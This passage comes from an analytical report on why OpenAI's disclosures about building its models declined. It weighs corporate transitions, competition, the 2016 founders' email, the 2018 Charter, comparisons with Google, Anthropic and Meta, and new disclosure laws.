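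The windows around Microsoft's investments cover just 15% of the period, so a match would be stronger evidence if someone had predicted in advance that only those investments mattered. But that prediction would have failed for the largest drop, because ChatGPT came out before the January 2023 window opened. GPT-4 falls into one of the Microsoft windows, but the match isn't stronger evidence if those windows are chosen after seeing that.

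A better argument for the transitions is that the four largest changes, in construction scores, safety evidence, publication gaps and the framework, all came within six months of one. If the four were independent and each had a 0.47 chance of falling that close to a transition, the chance that all four would is 0.47 to the fourth power, or about 5%.

The four matches are far from independent. All of them fall within the 18 months from November 2022 to May 2024, and the overlapping windows around the January 2023 investment and the board crisis cover that whole period. The four are therefore closer to a single match, with a probability of about a half. Those 18 months also brought ChatGPT's success, many competing models and the first promises to governments, any of which might have affected all four series.

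The result also depends on which change is counted as the largest. For publication gaps, the lack of any card for GPT-4 Turbo could count as a bigger change than the 87-day delay for GPT-4o, and GPT-4 Turbo was released just before the board crisis. For the framework, the largest change could be version 2, which was the first to include a publication clause and appeared 196 days before the recapitalization, just outside the window. With these two choices, only one of the four changes would fall in the six months after a transition, which is about what would be expected by chance.

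### The 2016 email and the 2018 Charter

Long before OpenAI took on investors, its leaders had discussed publishing less. On 2 January 2016, 22 days after OpenAI announced its founding, Sutskever wrote to Musk, Altman and Brockman that "it will make sense to start being less open" as their work on AI advanced. He argued that the name OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", to which Musk replied "Yup".

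Sutskever was responding to an article about the danger that AI might suddenly improve very fast. He argued that if a safe AI were harder to build than an unsafe one, open-sourcing everything would help someone unscrupulous with enough computing power to build the unsafe one first. His reason for not open-sourcing everything was safety, and he was writing about AI much more powerful than GPT-4.

OpenAI (2024) published the email only on 5 March 2024, to rebut a lawsuit by Musk, who had left OpenAI in 2018. The main text of OpenAI's post ends the quotation before an awkward clause. CMSWire prints the rest, in which Sutskever called sharing everything the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". CMSWire concludes that OpenAI's openness was mostly a recruiting tactic. One clause from one founder is weak evidence for that, but it does show that at least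 one of OpenAI's leaders regarded openness as temporary from the start.

The second piece of evidence is the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that OpenAI (2018) described as "recently published" in testimony to the US House of Representatives on 18 April 2018. In the Charter, OpenAI wrote that it published most of its AI research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important.

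The Charter's forecast was accurate. OpenAI has since disclosed less about how it builds its models and more evidence about their safety. It had also begun to act on the forecast before it became a capped-profit company. On 14 February 2019, 25 days before that change, OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2. It quoted the sentence and called the decision a possible early case of the concerns the Charter described, "which we expect may grow over time".

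OpenAI's tax filings contain a similar change. Every year the nonprofit has to describe its mission to the US tax authority, and in 2016 it wrote that it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, found that the 2018 text leaves this out. A nonprofit normally files its return for a year after that year has ended, so OpenAI may have made this edit after it created the new company.

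The Charter doesn't clearly predate the commercial plan either. According to OpenAI's 2024 post, its leaders realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year. Donations to the nonprofit over its whole life came to less than about $135 million. The leaders and Musk decided in late 2017 to create a for-profit entity. The Charter followed a few months later, before the legal form changed. Only the 2016 email came before both the decision and the change.

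These documents can be read in two ways. The first is that OpenAI followed a plan to share its research while its models were weak and to share less as they improved. On this reading, the 2019 conversion and Microsoft's money had little to do with the change, except that they made the models improve faster. Two facts support this reading. Sutskever held the same general view in 2016 and 2023, and OpenAI published the Charter years before it had anything like ChatGPT to protect.

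On the second reading, OpenAI stopped publishing for commercial reasons and later found old statements that made the decision look principled. It chose which emails to release, and released them to defend itself in court. Neither the email nor the Charter mentions competition as a reason to publish less, whereas the GPT-4 report names competition before safety. Sutskever also said in 2023 that OpenAI had been "flat out" wrong to share its research, which fits badly with the idea that openness was a planned first stage.

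The Charter was public in 2018, so the second reading can only mean that the idea didn't drive the decision, not that OpenAI invented it afterwards. But the first reading doesn't fit GPT-3 or gpt-oss well. Under the plan, OpenAI should have disclosed less about GPT-3 than about the weaker GPT-2, but it disclosed more. It also released gpt-oss in 2025 with a score of 5, although that model was stronger than GPT-4.

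So the email and the Charter are good evidence that some of OpenAI's leaders were willing to stop sharing before they had investors to please. They don't help much to explain why OpenAI stopped when it did, because neither sets a date or names a level of ability at which publishing a parameter count becomes dangerous.

The courts haven't settled whether OpenAI departed from its founding promises. In May 2026, Musk lost a federal case over the company's conversion, but the Associated Press reports that the judge dismissed it because the jury found that he had sued too late.

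### Google, Anthropic and Meta

Google, which has a different corporate structure, became more secretive about its models at about the same time as OpenAI. This makes it the best comparison for testing whether OpenAI's structure caused its secrecy. If it did, companies with other structures should have behaved differently.

Google's April 2022 paper on its language model PaLM gave the number of parameters (540 billion), training tokens (780 billion), layers, and chips (6,144 of Google's TPU v4). PaLM would score at least 6 on the seven-item checklist. In its May 2023 report on PaLM 2, Google withheld the model's size and the details of its architecture. PaLM 2 would score about 2, mostly from half marks. This fall of at least four points in 13 months is similar to OpenAI's.

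Google did not change its legal form, gain a new main investor or have a board crisis in those months. It did merge its two AI laboratories in April 2023, but it had already tightened its publishing rules. Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*, quoting The Washington Post, reports that Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, told staff in February 2023 to hold off sharing their work outside the company. Dean's researchers had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. The report attributes the change to the launch of ChatGPT three months earlier.

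Google tightened its rules a month before OpenAI published the GPT-4 report, so it wasn't copying that report. The two companies had very different owners but competed in the same market, and they stopped publishing details of how they built their models within half a year of each other. This is the strongest evidence that competition mattered more than corporate structure, but it does not explain why OpenAI had already left GPT-3.5 undocumented while Google was still publishing papers like PaLM's.

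Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, has always been a public benefit corporation, while OpenAI took that form only in 2025. Anthropic didn't publish a parameter count for Claude when it launched the model in March 2023, on the same day as GPT-4, or for the later versions that the Transparency Index has scored. A corporate conversion can't explain this, because Anthropic never went through one. But Anthropic isn't a fully independent case, because its founders brought OpenAI's ideas about safety with them. Safety concerns, which OpenAI's Charter predicted would reduce publishing, could explain the missing counts as well as competition could.

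Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic and OpenAI disclose very similar information, and so do Amazon and Google. All four belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, as does Meta. In the 2025 Index, these five companies scored between 31 and 46 out of 100, in the middle of the field. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have no incentive to earn a high one. The five include a company under a nonprofit's control, a public benefit corporation and three ordinary listed companies, so legal form seems to make little difference to their scores.

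Meta complicates the argument from competition. It faced the same rivals in 2023 but responded by letting people download its Llama models, and it came first in the Index that year. By 2025 it had fallen to last of the six companies scored in every edition, although its legal form and controlling shareholder had not changed. Competition can evidently lead a company towards openness or away from it. A company with a leading product has technical details worth protecting, while one that is trying to catch up may gain more by giving its model away. But Google, which was also trying to catch up with ChatGPT, became more secretive, perhaps because it had a large search business to defend.

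Meta also reorganised its AI work during this period, and Wan and colleagues list this among the year's notable changes in the industry, alongside OpenAI's change of corporate status. The reorganisation could be counted as a transition near Meta's decline, but with a loose enough definition, every large company has had a recent transition.

### New laws and a new structure at the same time

OpenAI's legal duties changed at almost the same time as its recapitalization on 28 October 2025, which makes the effect of the recapitalization on disclosure hard to isolate. It should otherwise be the best test of whether legal form matters, because it is the only change of form since the one in 2019. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. A change in OpenAI's documents in 2026 could come from the new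 structure, the new laws or both.

State officials helped to design the structure, so the two causes aren't separate. OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware reviewed the plan for more than a year and withdrew its objections only after changes that kept the nonprofit in charge.

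The new structure did bring a few duties to publish. OpenAI agreed to them in a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), signed the day before the recapitalization. The company has to keep publishing the Charter, in which it predicted that it would publish less, and issue "fully public reports at least annually" on its progress towards its mission. The memorandum does not require it to publish system cards, test results or any facts about how it builds its models.

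Most of what OpenAI promised to share under the memorandum goes to the Attorney General, not the public. Senior managers must be available to meet the office every quarter, and directors from the nonprofit twice a year. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or mission. The memorandum also confirms that the board's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release even when a model is below the risk thresholds, though the committee can do this without telling anyone outside OpenAI.

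The dates can't separate the effects of corporate structure from those of law, but the documents can to some extent, because each rule requires its own kind of document. GPT-6 Astra scores half a point higher than GPT-5 for construction details, but only because of the training-data summary that European law requires. On its system card alone, it would score half a point lower than GPT-5. So OpenAI's voluntary disclosure of construction details fell slightly after the recapitalization, and the legally required summary more than made up for the drop.

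Even the small fall in voluntary disclosure is hard to attribute to the new corporate structure. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about six months after the recapitalization and described its training data in nearly the same words as for GPT-5. It didn't cut the passage until Astra, more than ten months after the recapitalization.

The safety documents show even less sign of an abrupt change. The GPT-5 card, published in August 2025 before SB 53 or the new corporate structure existed, already contained the risk assessments and the account of outside testing that the law now requires. OpenAI's most unusual disclosures of 2026, the advance notices about Astra and the embedded assessments, came after the Hugging Face breach in July, which is much closer to them in time than the recapitalization and a more obvious reason for them.

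A stock market listing would be another transition. When OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for one in June 2026, it was valued at $852 billion but had not publicly disclosed how much money it was making, according to the Associated Press. To list, it would have to publish its finances and main business risks. Investors would probably learn OpenAI's total spending on computing, but securities law would not normally require it to disclose how much of that went into training any one model.
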